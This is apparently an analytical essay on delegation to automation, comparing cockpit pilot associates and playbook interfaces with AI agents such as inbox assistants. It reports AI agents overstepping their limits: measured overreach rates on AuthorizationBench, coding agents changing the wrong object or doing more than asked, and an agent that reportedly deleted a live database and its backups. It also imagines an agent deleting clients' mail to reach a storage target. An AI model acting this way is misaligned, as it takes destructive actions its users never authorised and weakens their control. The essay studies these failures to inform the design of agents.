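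The constitution relies more on judgement about what people would want. It tells Claude to avoid high-stakes actions that the people it answers to have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. On its own, that test could allow an action that Emily never authorised but would have welcomed. Other parts are stricter. In an example about code, Claude should point out additional bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them, which is the distinction Emily's agent missed. The constitution also recommends pausing for confirmation just before a destructive action. If another AI agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved, which it may need to check.

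These documents guide training, but a trained model can still depart from them. In the AuthorizationBench pairs that tested ordinary pressures, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in 18.4% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 25.1%. Zhang and colleagues scored the models against each task's contract rather than either company's document, so the figures don't measure compliance with those documents.

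## Letting users state goals instead of inferring them

When a pilot presses a button marked "Attack", a cockpit aid doesn't need to infer the task. Most of the aids described so far inferred the task and then changed the displays. They are called adaptive systems because they change their own behaviour, whereas an adaptable system is changed by its user. The helicopter's task buttons made the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate slightly adaptable, because pilots could use them to replace a wrong inference. In a fully adaptable cockpit, the crew would have made every such change.

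### Adaptiveness, workload and unpredictability

The usual argument for adaptive systems is that they save work, since people rarely bother to adjust a system themselves. Funk and Miller think this argument leaves out unpredictability, by which they mean a system's tendency to act in ways its user did not expect or want, even if they are technically right. They propose a three-way trade-off in which a designer can make a system fit the situation better by giving the user more to do, by letting the automation decide more and so become less predictable, or by a mix of the two.

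In a fully adaptable cockpit, the copilot sets up the screens at the start of an attack by calling up the weapons page, changing the map symbols and setting the zoom. The copilot knows what changed, but has to make three adjustments at a busy moment. In a fully adaptive cockpit, the aid makes all three when it infers an attack. The screens may end up identical, and the copilot doesn't have to adjust them, but does have to find out what changed and why.

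Funk and Miller conclude that a system that must adapt to complex situations probably can't both reduce workload and be perfectly predictable. They offer this as a way of thinking about design and don't measure adaptability, workload or predictability.

Unpredictability can also create work. Suppose a pilot takes 3 seconds to state a task. Inference takes the pilot no time when it is right, but it is wrong one time in ten, and the pilot takes 15 seconds to repair each mistake. Inference then takes 1.5 seconds on average, half as long as stating the task. But if the pilot also spends 2 seconds checking the screens after every change, the average rises to 3.5 seconds and stating the task is quicker.

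The tradeoff between effort and predictability isn't fixed, either. If one press of "Attack" makes all three adjustments, and the copilot learned in training what the button does, the change is both easy and predictable. Delegation interfaces try to offer the same combination for much larger tasks.

### Calling a play

In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman propose that people delegate to automation much as they would to capable subordinates. They call their design a playbook, after the book of set moves a sports team learns. A coach names a play, and the players know roughly what to do but work out the details on the field.

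In the software version, the user and an automated planner share a task model that breaks each large task into smaller ones. The helicopter's aid used its task model to recognise what a crew was doing, whereas a playbook's user picks a task from the model. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, distinguishes five things a supervisor can hand over, each of which gives the machine a different duty:

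| What the supervisor gives | Example | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | "Put that airfield out of action" | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| A plan | "Fly an airfield denial mission" | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| A prohibition | "Don't fly through this valley" | Avoid it if possible, and report if not |
| A requirement | "Use this staging point" | Meet it if possible, and report if not |
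| A policy | "Video matters more than routine messages" | Choose whatever scores best under these priorities |

Miller illustrates the idea with a prototype for planning missions by uncrewed combat aircraft. When the mission leader opens it, the screen shows three plays: Interdiction, Airfield Denial, and Suppress Enemy Air Defenses. The leader chooses Airfield Denial, which in the task model consists of flying in, attacking and flying out, and may also include an attack on air defences.

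The leader must then supply four locations: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The leader selects each item from a menu and clicks on a map, so the software doesn't have to infer which airfield the leader means. The leader can also pick the aircraft or leave that choice to the planner.

At this point the leader can press "Finish Plan" and let the planner do the rest. A workable plan for several aircraft can take as few as five selections, presumably the play and its four locations. A leader who cares how the aircraft arrive can open the ingress task, which offers a choice between flying in formation and dispersing, and below that a take-off followed by one or more legs to specified locations. The leader might choose dispersed flight, add a waypoint, and leave the attack and the return to the planner.

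Suppose the route from home base through the three other locations and back is 850 kilometres and the aircraft have fuel for 1,000. If the leader's waypoint adds 200 kilometres, no plan can satisfy every instruction. The planner has to report this, and the leader can then move the waypoint or choose other aircraft. The planner can decide what the leader left open, but it can't drop the waypoint to make the plan work.

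This prototype accepted only plans and requirements, so the leader could order an airfield denial mission but couldn't ask for the airfield to be put out of action by whatever method worked best. The leader also couldn't define a new play. Miller thought supporting prohibitions would take a fairly small addition. Supporting goals would require a task model that linked plans to the goals they serve, like the graph that the Pilot's Associate searched to infer intent.

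### Experiments with plays and automatic changes

The best-known tests of a playbook used RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of robots. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments in which participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the condition, participants could call plays, steer robots by setting waypoints, or do both.

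In the first experiment, the opposing team was unpredictably offensive or defensive, and the playbook raised participants' success rate and shortened their missions. In the second, participants did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract an instruction could be and whether a play could go to one robot or several. The flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but had no advantage with eight.

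It makes sense that flexibility helps, because a participant can take over a robot when no play suits the situation. The experiments support flexible playbooks over restricted ones, but participants chose the robots' behaviour in every condition, so the results can't show whether a playbook beats software that infers what its user wants and acts on it. Miller, one of the researchers, had also helped develop the idea they were testing.

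An experiment on drone cameras came closer to comparing user control with automatic control. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe three ways of switching an operator's view between two distant drones. In the first, the view jumped straight to the second drone's camera. In the second, it rose automatically, paused for two seconds high above the second drone, and descended. In the third, the operator could look around from the high point and decide when to descend. The results favoured the third method. But operators who controlled the pause could also make it longer, and Ruff and Calhoun note that a longer automatic pause might work as well.

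It is also somewhat unclear why automatic adaptation helps when it does. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, changed the level of automation based on participants' performance in one group and on elapsed time in another. The groups did not perform significantly differently, so the study gives no evidence that responding to performance was useful. Any change in level may have refreshed participants' attention. However, the performance-based group had more changes, and the researchers recommended a follow-up in which each participant in one group would get the same changes as a partner in the other.

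### Choosing when there is little time

The main objection to adaptable systems is that choosing is itself a task. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) points out that having to choose can intrude on pilots when they are already overtaxed and most need automation. The RoboFlag results fit this objection but don't prove it. Flexibility stopped helping when the number of robots each participant supervised doubled to eight, but eight may simply have been too many to steer by hand.

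A playbook lets the user decide how much to specify. The mission leader can spend an hour on the details beforehand or make five selections and press "Finish Plan". This works best when the user can foresee the task. Miller's prototype was for planning on the ground, and he describes use in flight as a continuing challenge. If the aircraft are already airborne, for example, the software should leave out the take-off without the leader having to say so.

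Giving users a small choice may also add little work. In Vogl and colleagues' experiment with Army aviators, workload averaged about 61 out of 100 on the Task Load Index when aviators could decline a handover and 62 when they couldn't. A combined analysis of ten workload measures showed no significant difference. Aviators averaged 69 on the radio task with the choice and 44 without it, perhaps because they could give the radio to the software when it suited them.

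Other results from the same experiment were more mixed. Aviators with the choice scored higher on questions about what was going on (0.84 against 0.64 out of 1) but lower on questions about what was on the screen at that moment (0.56 against 0.64). One question of the first kind was about which tasks the software had been handling, which is easier to answer for someone who made that decision. The evidence of greater trust was that aviators looked less at tasks the software was doing, but their ratings of trust hardly changed. Accepting the software's suggestion also took less thought than choosing and filling in a play, because the software had already picked the task.

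Automatic adaptation isn't necessarily better under stress, either. *Teaming with Technology*, a review of adaptive automation, concludes that such automation reliably reduces workload, but also describes experiments in which people under high stress worked more actively and felt more confident with adaptable controls. Feeling more confident doesn't mean they performed better, but these results count against the idea that busy people always prefer to have the choice made for them.

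More choice does not always help. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting people choose how much the automation explained did not make them more accurate than a fixed setting did. Separate settings for each task can also be hard to keep track of. In Ruff and Calhoun's drone simulations, participants assigned jobs to drones and then planned the routes. They were faster when both tasks had similar levels of automation than when one level was high and the other low. A follow-up with a heavier workload found further signs that people with mixed levels lost track of what the automation was set to do. A few broad settings may therefore work better than a separate one for each task.

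Miller and Dorneich accept that any reduction in workload means giving up some control. They warn against relying too heavily on inferred intent and recommend letting users vary how much control they hand over. They also report that users' initial ideas about how to work with an associate often changed after a short time using a real one. Users can save effort during a task by making choices in advance, but they need an easy way to revise those choices later.

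### What an explicit request leaves open

An AI agent may still have to infer what its user wants, even when the user states a goal. "Tidy my inbox" is vague, but a more careful request, such as "Archive newsletters older than a month, but leave anything from clients," includes an action, a scope and an exception.

The agent still has to decide whether a supplier's monthly price list is a newsletter, and whether a payment notice from a client's accounting system counts as mail from a client. It has to infer whether the user would also like a rule for future newsletters. The user didn't forbid unsubscribing from the newsletters, probably because they never thought of it. So stating the goal explicitly removes most of the doubt about it, but the agent still has to infer what the words cover and what the user would object to.

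Such details can matter a lot. The models that Poelitz and colleagues tested made no errors with very detailed instructions but many with vague ones. The agents in Gulati and colleagues' office tasks often went ahead without asking for information they needed.

A prompt can also leave unclear which kind of delegation the user intends. Suppose the user writes, "Archive the old newsletters to free some storage." In many mail services, archived messages still take up space. If the request is a plan, the agent should archive the newsletters and report that this freed no storage. If it is a goal, Miller's scheme lets the agent use any available means, which could include deleting the newsletters. The agent should treat this request as a plan, because the user named a reversible action and deletion may be permanent.

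A prompt resembles a playbook call in that a few words can start a long series of actions whose details the user leaves to the machine. But a play has a meaning already shared by its user and the planner, unlike "tidy". The Airfield Denial play also has four blanks that the leader must fill in, while a language model can produce a plausible plan for the inbox even if the user never specifies the scope.

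A language model is also less certain than a playbook planner to report that a request is impossible. Suppose the user asks for 5 gigabytes of free space without removing client mail, but the rest of the mailbox totals only 3. The planner would report that it can't meet both conditions. A language model might do the same, or it might reach 5 gigabytes by deciding that people who haven't written for two years are no longer clients and deleting their mail.

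In other respects a prompt is better than Miller's prototype, because it can express a goal, a prohibition or a set of priorities, and can describe a task that nobody has planned for. Writing a typical prompt is therefore closer to handing over a goal with a few requirements than to calling a play.

For tasks that recur, a developer could combine the two. A "newsletter sweep" might have four required fields: which senders, how old, whether to archive or label, and what to leave alone. The agent could fill in what the user wrote in the prompt and leave the other fields blank, so the user sees what is missing before the agent acts. The user could answer "which senders" by selecting a few example messages, much as the mission leader clicks on the map. For a task the user will do only once, one good clarifying question would probably take less effort. Limits that apply to every task, such as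 never emptying the trash, would fit better in a standing permission rule than in each play.

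## Where the comparison between cockpits and AI assistants breaks down

The case for applying cockpit lessons to AI agents rests on three premises:

1. Cockpit aids and AI agents both infer a hidden goal from partial evidence.
2. The aids' difficulties came from having to do this, and not only from the technology of their time.
3. AI agents work under the conditions that produced those difficulties.

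All three claims are partly true, but a designer who accepted them without qualification would copy some remedies that depended on a trained crew, a written plan or a pilot who never left the cockpit.

### What the software has to infer

Software has to infer intent both when a helicopter pilot turns hard behind a ridge and when a user types "tidy my inbox." In the helicopter, the main uncertainty was which of a known set of tasks the crew was performing. An AI agent is usually told the task, but it must still determine which objects the words refer to and how much the request covers.

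*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 69 routine jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a project's code or silencing an alert. Each instruction had 32 versions, which differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect shared systems. Across five combinations of agent and model, agents changed the wrong object, did more than the job required, or both in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Vague references to the object, such as "the old one", were the main source of wrong-object errors.

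These rates don't describe ordinary use, because only one version in 32 was fully explicit and the agents ran with confirmation switched off. But they support the premise that agents act on partial evidence. They also suggest that the helicopter's task buttons would be a limited remedy, because a button labelled "Delete old branch" would look right even if the agent was deleting the wrong branch.

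### Which problems better technology would have solved

Some of the cockpit aids' difficulties came from the technology of their time. According to the Good Science Project, early planning for the Pilot's Associate suggested that it might need a computer about ten times as powerful as those available. Cockpit noise also limited its speech recognition to about fifty simple commands. A pilot couldn't tell the software in a sentence that the crew was breaking off an attack, so it had to infer more than it would today.

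Banks and Lizza, who ran the programme for the Air Force, wrote in 1991 that methods for reasoning under uncertainty and modelling pilots needed more research before they could support the design. The aids may therefore have tended to settle on one interpretation because of what engineers could build at the time, so this tendency is only weak evidence that the engineers thought one interpretation was enough.

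Better computers would not have removed the ambiguity, because a left turn can fit several plans. People have the same trouble, as Microsoft's experts did when they watched Excel users. Better inference also would not have settled whether the aid should be allowed to send a spot report without the copilot's approval. The comparison therefore holds for ambiguous behaviour and for permission, but much less for slow software and limited speech.

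### An earlier attempt to transfer the lessons

In *Abnormal Situation Management in Petrochemical Plants* (1996), Cochran, Miller and Bullemer compared cockpit associates with AEGIS, a system they were developing for plant operators. Honeywell led the $16.6 million programme with the seven largest US petrochemical companies and two software companies. The first two columns below come from their comparison, and the third adds a typical inbox agent.

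| | Military cockpit | Petrochemical plant | Inbox agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | 1 or 2 | 5 to 15 | Usually 1 |
| Time for a critical decision | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to hours | Often hours |
| User training | "Unequaled" | Varies | Usually none |
| Similarity of equipment | High | None | Mailboxes differ widely |
| Who controls the system's autonomy | The pilot | Depends on the situation, company policy and operator | The user, sometimes within an employer's limits |

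Cochran and colleagues argued that two settings can differ greatly without needing different designs. Cockpit designers can't foresee every problem because an enemy is trying to surprise the crew, and plant designers can't because too many things can go wrong in combination. Both have to build a system that remains useful when something unexpected happens.

A plan to adapt cockpit aids for industrial plants reused their approach to information, which was to track what users were doing, what they needed to know, which displays were available and what mattered most. It borrowed little of the software's architecture, because a plant has many users and a much smaller budget. The plan had not been tested in a working plant, but its method is still useful to designers of AI agents, who can ask whether each difference between a cockpit and their own setting changes the design.

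### Tasks, plans and training

The helicopter's task model covered essentially everything a crew could do in the aircraft, but nobody can write such a list for email. This difference weakens the case for matching a user's actions to stored templates or letting the user correct an agent by choosing from a menu of tasks, and it gives designers more reason to expect gaps. Even for the cockpit, Cochran and colleagues thought designers could list perhaps 25% of possible problems in advance. An AI agent is likely to meet more unforeseen goals, and it can't infer a goal that is missing from its prior.

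A crew also had a written mission plan, so CAMA could detect that a pilot had left the planned track by comparing the track with the aircraft's position. An inbox user usually has no written plan, so this kind of error detection transfers poorly. An agent can write a plan and ask the user to accept it, but an accepted plan is weaker evidence of the user's goals than preflight orders are of a crew's. Users may accept a plausible plan after a quick glance, and a later departure from it may only show that they never agreed with that step.

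The pilots in the 1998 simulation each had almost 25 hours of training before they rated the helicopter's aid, whereas an AI agent's user has probably had none. Miller and Hannen also kept the displays close to standard formats, because they considered a completely new interface for each situation unacceptable. The pilots therefore had good reason to find the aid predictable. An AI agent may compose a new plan for every request, so the pilots' acceptance is weak evidence that ordinary users will accept an agent's mistakes. Users' lack of training also makes the evidence that people miss errors in automation more worrying, because if trained pilots approve bad clearances, untrained users probably won't do better with an agent's requests for approval.

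### Time, lasting actions and absent users

Miller and Hannen wrote that designers might sometimes sacrifice flexibility, and even the operator's autonomy, for a faster reaction. A crew under fire may benefit from an aid that changes the map first and accepts corrections afterwards. An inbox agent can usually wait, so the case for asking before acting is stronger. It should still ask early, because a user at lunch may take an hour to answer.

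The aids' mistakes in the 1998 simulation changed only the screens. *Designing for Doubt* similarly contrasts chatbots, whose users can read a wrong answer and discard it, with agents, whose wrong actions can persist after the conversation ends. It adds that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections are possible later. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS in which an agent was reportedly working on a test environment when it deleted the live database and its backups. The deletion disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on the system.

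The cockpit aids' record of tolerable mistakes provides little evidence of how users will react to lasting ones. The possibility of lasting mistakes also strengthens the case for limits agreed in advance. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect shared or live systems.

Pilots also stayed with their aircraft, so they could usually notice a wrong display and correct it before much else depended on it. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that works without step-by-step input gives its user fewer chances to intervene, and that an unnoticed error can affect its later actions. If an agent makes 20 independent assumptions during a task, each with a 98% chance of being right, it has about a two-in-three chance of getting them all right. A user watching the agent could correct some of the mistakes as they happened.

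When the user is away, an assistant also misses information about the goal. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants often didn't mention preferences, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent violate them. An unattended agent gets no such correction. An easy override can make up for imperfect inference in a cockpit, but it helps less when the user isn't watching. This strengthens the case for granting the assistant authority in advance, as the air force did with automatic ground-collision avoidance.

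### What language models do better

Language models remove some of the limits that shaped the cockpit aids. A pilot could press a button to replace "Actions on Contact" with "Attack", but couldn't tell the aid why. A user can tell an inbox agent, "Keep everything from suppliers, because we're in a dispute with one of them." The agent can then apply that reason to messages the user didn't mention, such as an invoice forwarded by a colleague.

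The user can also ask what the agent means by "old newsletters" and correct the answer before the agent moves anything. The agent can propose interpretations that no designer listed, and it can ask the user about two of them in ordinary words. This makes it easier for users to state their goals and weakens the case for inferring them silently.

A general model could also remove the need to build a different associate for each setting. Cochran and colleagues needed a way to do this quickly and cheaply because no two plants were alike. An AI agent can work with an unfamiliar mailbox without an engineer first describing every task its owner might perform.

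These advantages help most when the user knows something the agent doesn't and takes part in the conversation, and less when the user wrongly believes everything is clear. A fluent explanation can also contain errors, and a user may find it more convincing than a short label on a button.

### How strong the cockpit evidence is

Much of the favourable evidence for the helicopter's aid comes from eight pilots who rated a simulation with one inferred task. Small groups are common in this field for practical reasons. Brand and Schulte explain that their helicopter associate needed experienced military pilots and extensive training, and that complex missions are hard to reproduce exactly. They explored how pilots reacted to particular interventions rather than testing hypotheses, so their results don't show which feature helped.

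Working systems are also scarce in the research literature. For a 2024 review, Vogl and colleagues searched for the previous decade's work on adaptive automation in aviation and retrieved 2,555 records, about half of them duplicates. After screening titles and abstracts, they read 133 articles in full. Only 13 of these actually applied adaptive automation. Most of the others were literature reviews, design specifications or conceptual papers.

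Many of the broader lessons come from people who built the aids. Miller and Dorneich present theirs as personal opinion and say they lack comprehensive knowledge of the field. Miller also co-wrote the paper on the 1998 ratings, the argument that perfect inference might not be enough, and the proposal for playbooks, so agreement among these works is not independent confirmation. But people who worked on the aids can report things that outsiders would struggle to learn. Miller and Dorneich recall that interface design typically took 5% or less of the effort in associate programmes, although it proved critical to whether pilots accepted the result.

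There is even less evidence from operational use. Ramon Lopez reported for FlightGlobal in 2000 that the US Army planned to fit the helicopter's aid to Apaches during an upgrade. Boeing had given more than 44 demonstration flights in July and August 1999. Neither the plan nor the demonstrations can show how crews would use such an aid over several years, during which they might stop reading the task buttons or learn to work around its mistakes.

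Tests with a few crews are enough to show that an aid can confuse a deliberate attack with a surprise contact, but not that four buttons made pilots tolerate the confusion. The best controlled evidence is about how people supervise automation in general. Olson and Sarter's study of clearances and Layton and colleagues' study of route planning each tested 30 airline pilots on scenarios with planted problems. The finding that experts can approve a bad proposal is therefore better supported than most findings about inferring a pilot's intent.

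### A trial with 23 pilots

The closest to a direct test of a modern assistant in a cockpit is *A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned 23 volunteer pilots to one of two assistants in a flight simulator. In scenarios based on real accidents in mountainous terrain, pilots had to take off from Telluride, Colorado, in a fully loaded Beech G36, a light single-engine aircraft, at 39°C. The heat and altitude left the aircraft barely able to climb, and the wind favoured a runway that led towards a box canyon.

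One group had LISA, which monitored the simulated aircraft, compared its state with past accidents and near-accidents, and gave short spoken and written alerts without being asked. LISA used rules and machine learning and was not a chatbot. The other group could question Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model, by voice or text. Arnold and colleagues had connected the model to aircraft manuals, flying videos and information about runways. Pilots knew they were testing an assistant but not which one the researchers had designed.

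In the first scenario, the engine had partly failed. The visible sign was a reading of about 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and pilots could pass only by abandoning the take-off. In the second, the engine worked, but pilots had to choose a runway, set the flaps correctly and climb to 14,500 feet. They had two attempts.

| Outcome | With LISA | With the chatbot available |
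|---|---|---|
| Abandoned the take-off with a failing engine | 80% | 0% |
| Climbed safely in the second scenario | 100% | 36% |

The differences are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, even with groups this small. In the first scenario, a pilot who hadn't noticed the low reading had no obvious reason to ask about it. Any assistant that waits for a question has this weakness, including an inbox agent that mentions a risk only if the user asks.

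By the second scenario, nine of the eleven pilots with the chatbot had stopped using it. It told the other two to extend the flaps slightly for takeoff, wrongly applying to the G36 what works for most training aircraft. The G36 needed its flaps up in these conditions. The advice confirmed what many pilots already believed, and both pilots who received it crashed.

Arnold and colleagues concluded that a naive assistant can increase fatal accidents. The two crashes show how false advice can contribute to a fatal accident, but the trial had no group without an assistant, so it couldn't measure an increase. The percentages also imply that five of the nine pilots who ignored the chatbot in the second scenario crashed.

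The trial also does not show that alerting was better simply because it was proactive. LISA could read the aircraft's instruments, while the chatbot depended on what pilots told it. LISA also warned about the dangerous runway and reminded pilots to set the flaps, and Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios are trivial with the right information. An alerting system with false information might have done worse than a chatbot that pilots could ignore. Neither assistant had to infer an uncertain goal, because every pilot had the same instruction to complete the flight safely. The trial therefore supports brief, accurate warnings at the right moment, but it does not show how well an assistant would do if it had to work out what the pilot wanted.

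Newer models still make the kind of error that produced the flap advice. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested language-model agents on aircraft emergency procedures and found that they made mistakes when general knowledge conflicted with a particular aircraft's requirements. The agents also left out steps when repeating a procedure. An inbox agent could make a similar mistake by applying a sensible general rule about old email to a company that has to keep it.

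*Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) describes a later test of a language-model assistant in flight. Twenty-four pilots from the US Air Force's test pilot school flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without it, which provides the unaided comparison that Arnold and colleagues' trial lacked. The assistant searched manuals and checklists on an iPad and returned guidance within seconds. In January 2026, the researchers were still analysing its effects on workload, decisions and diagnosis.
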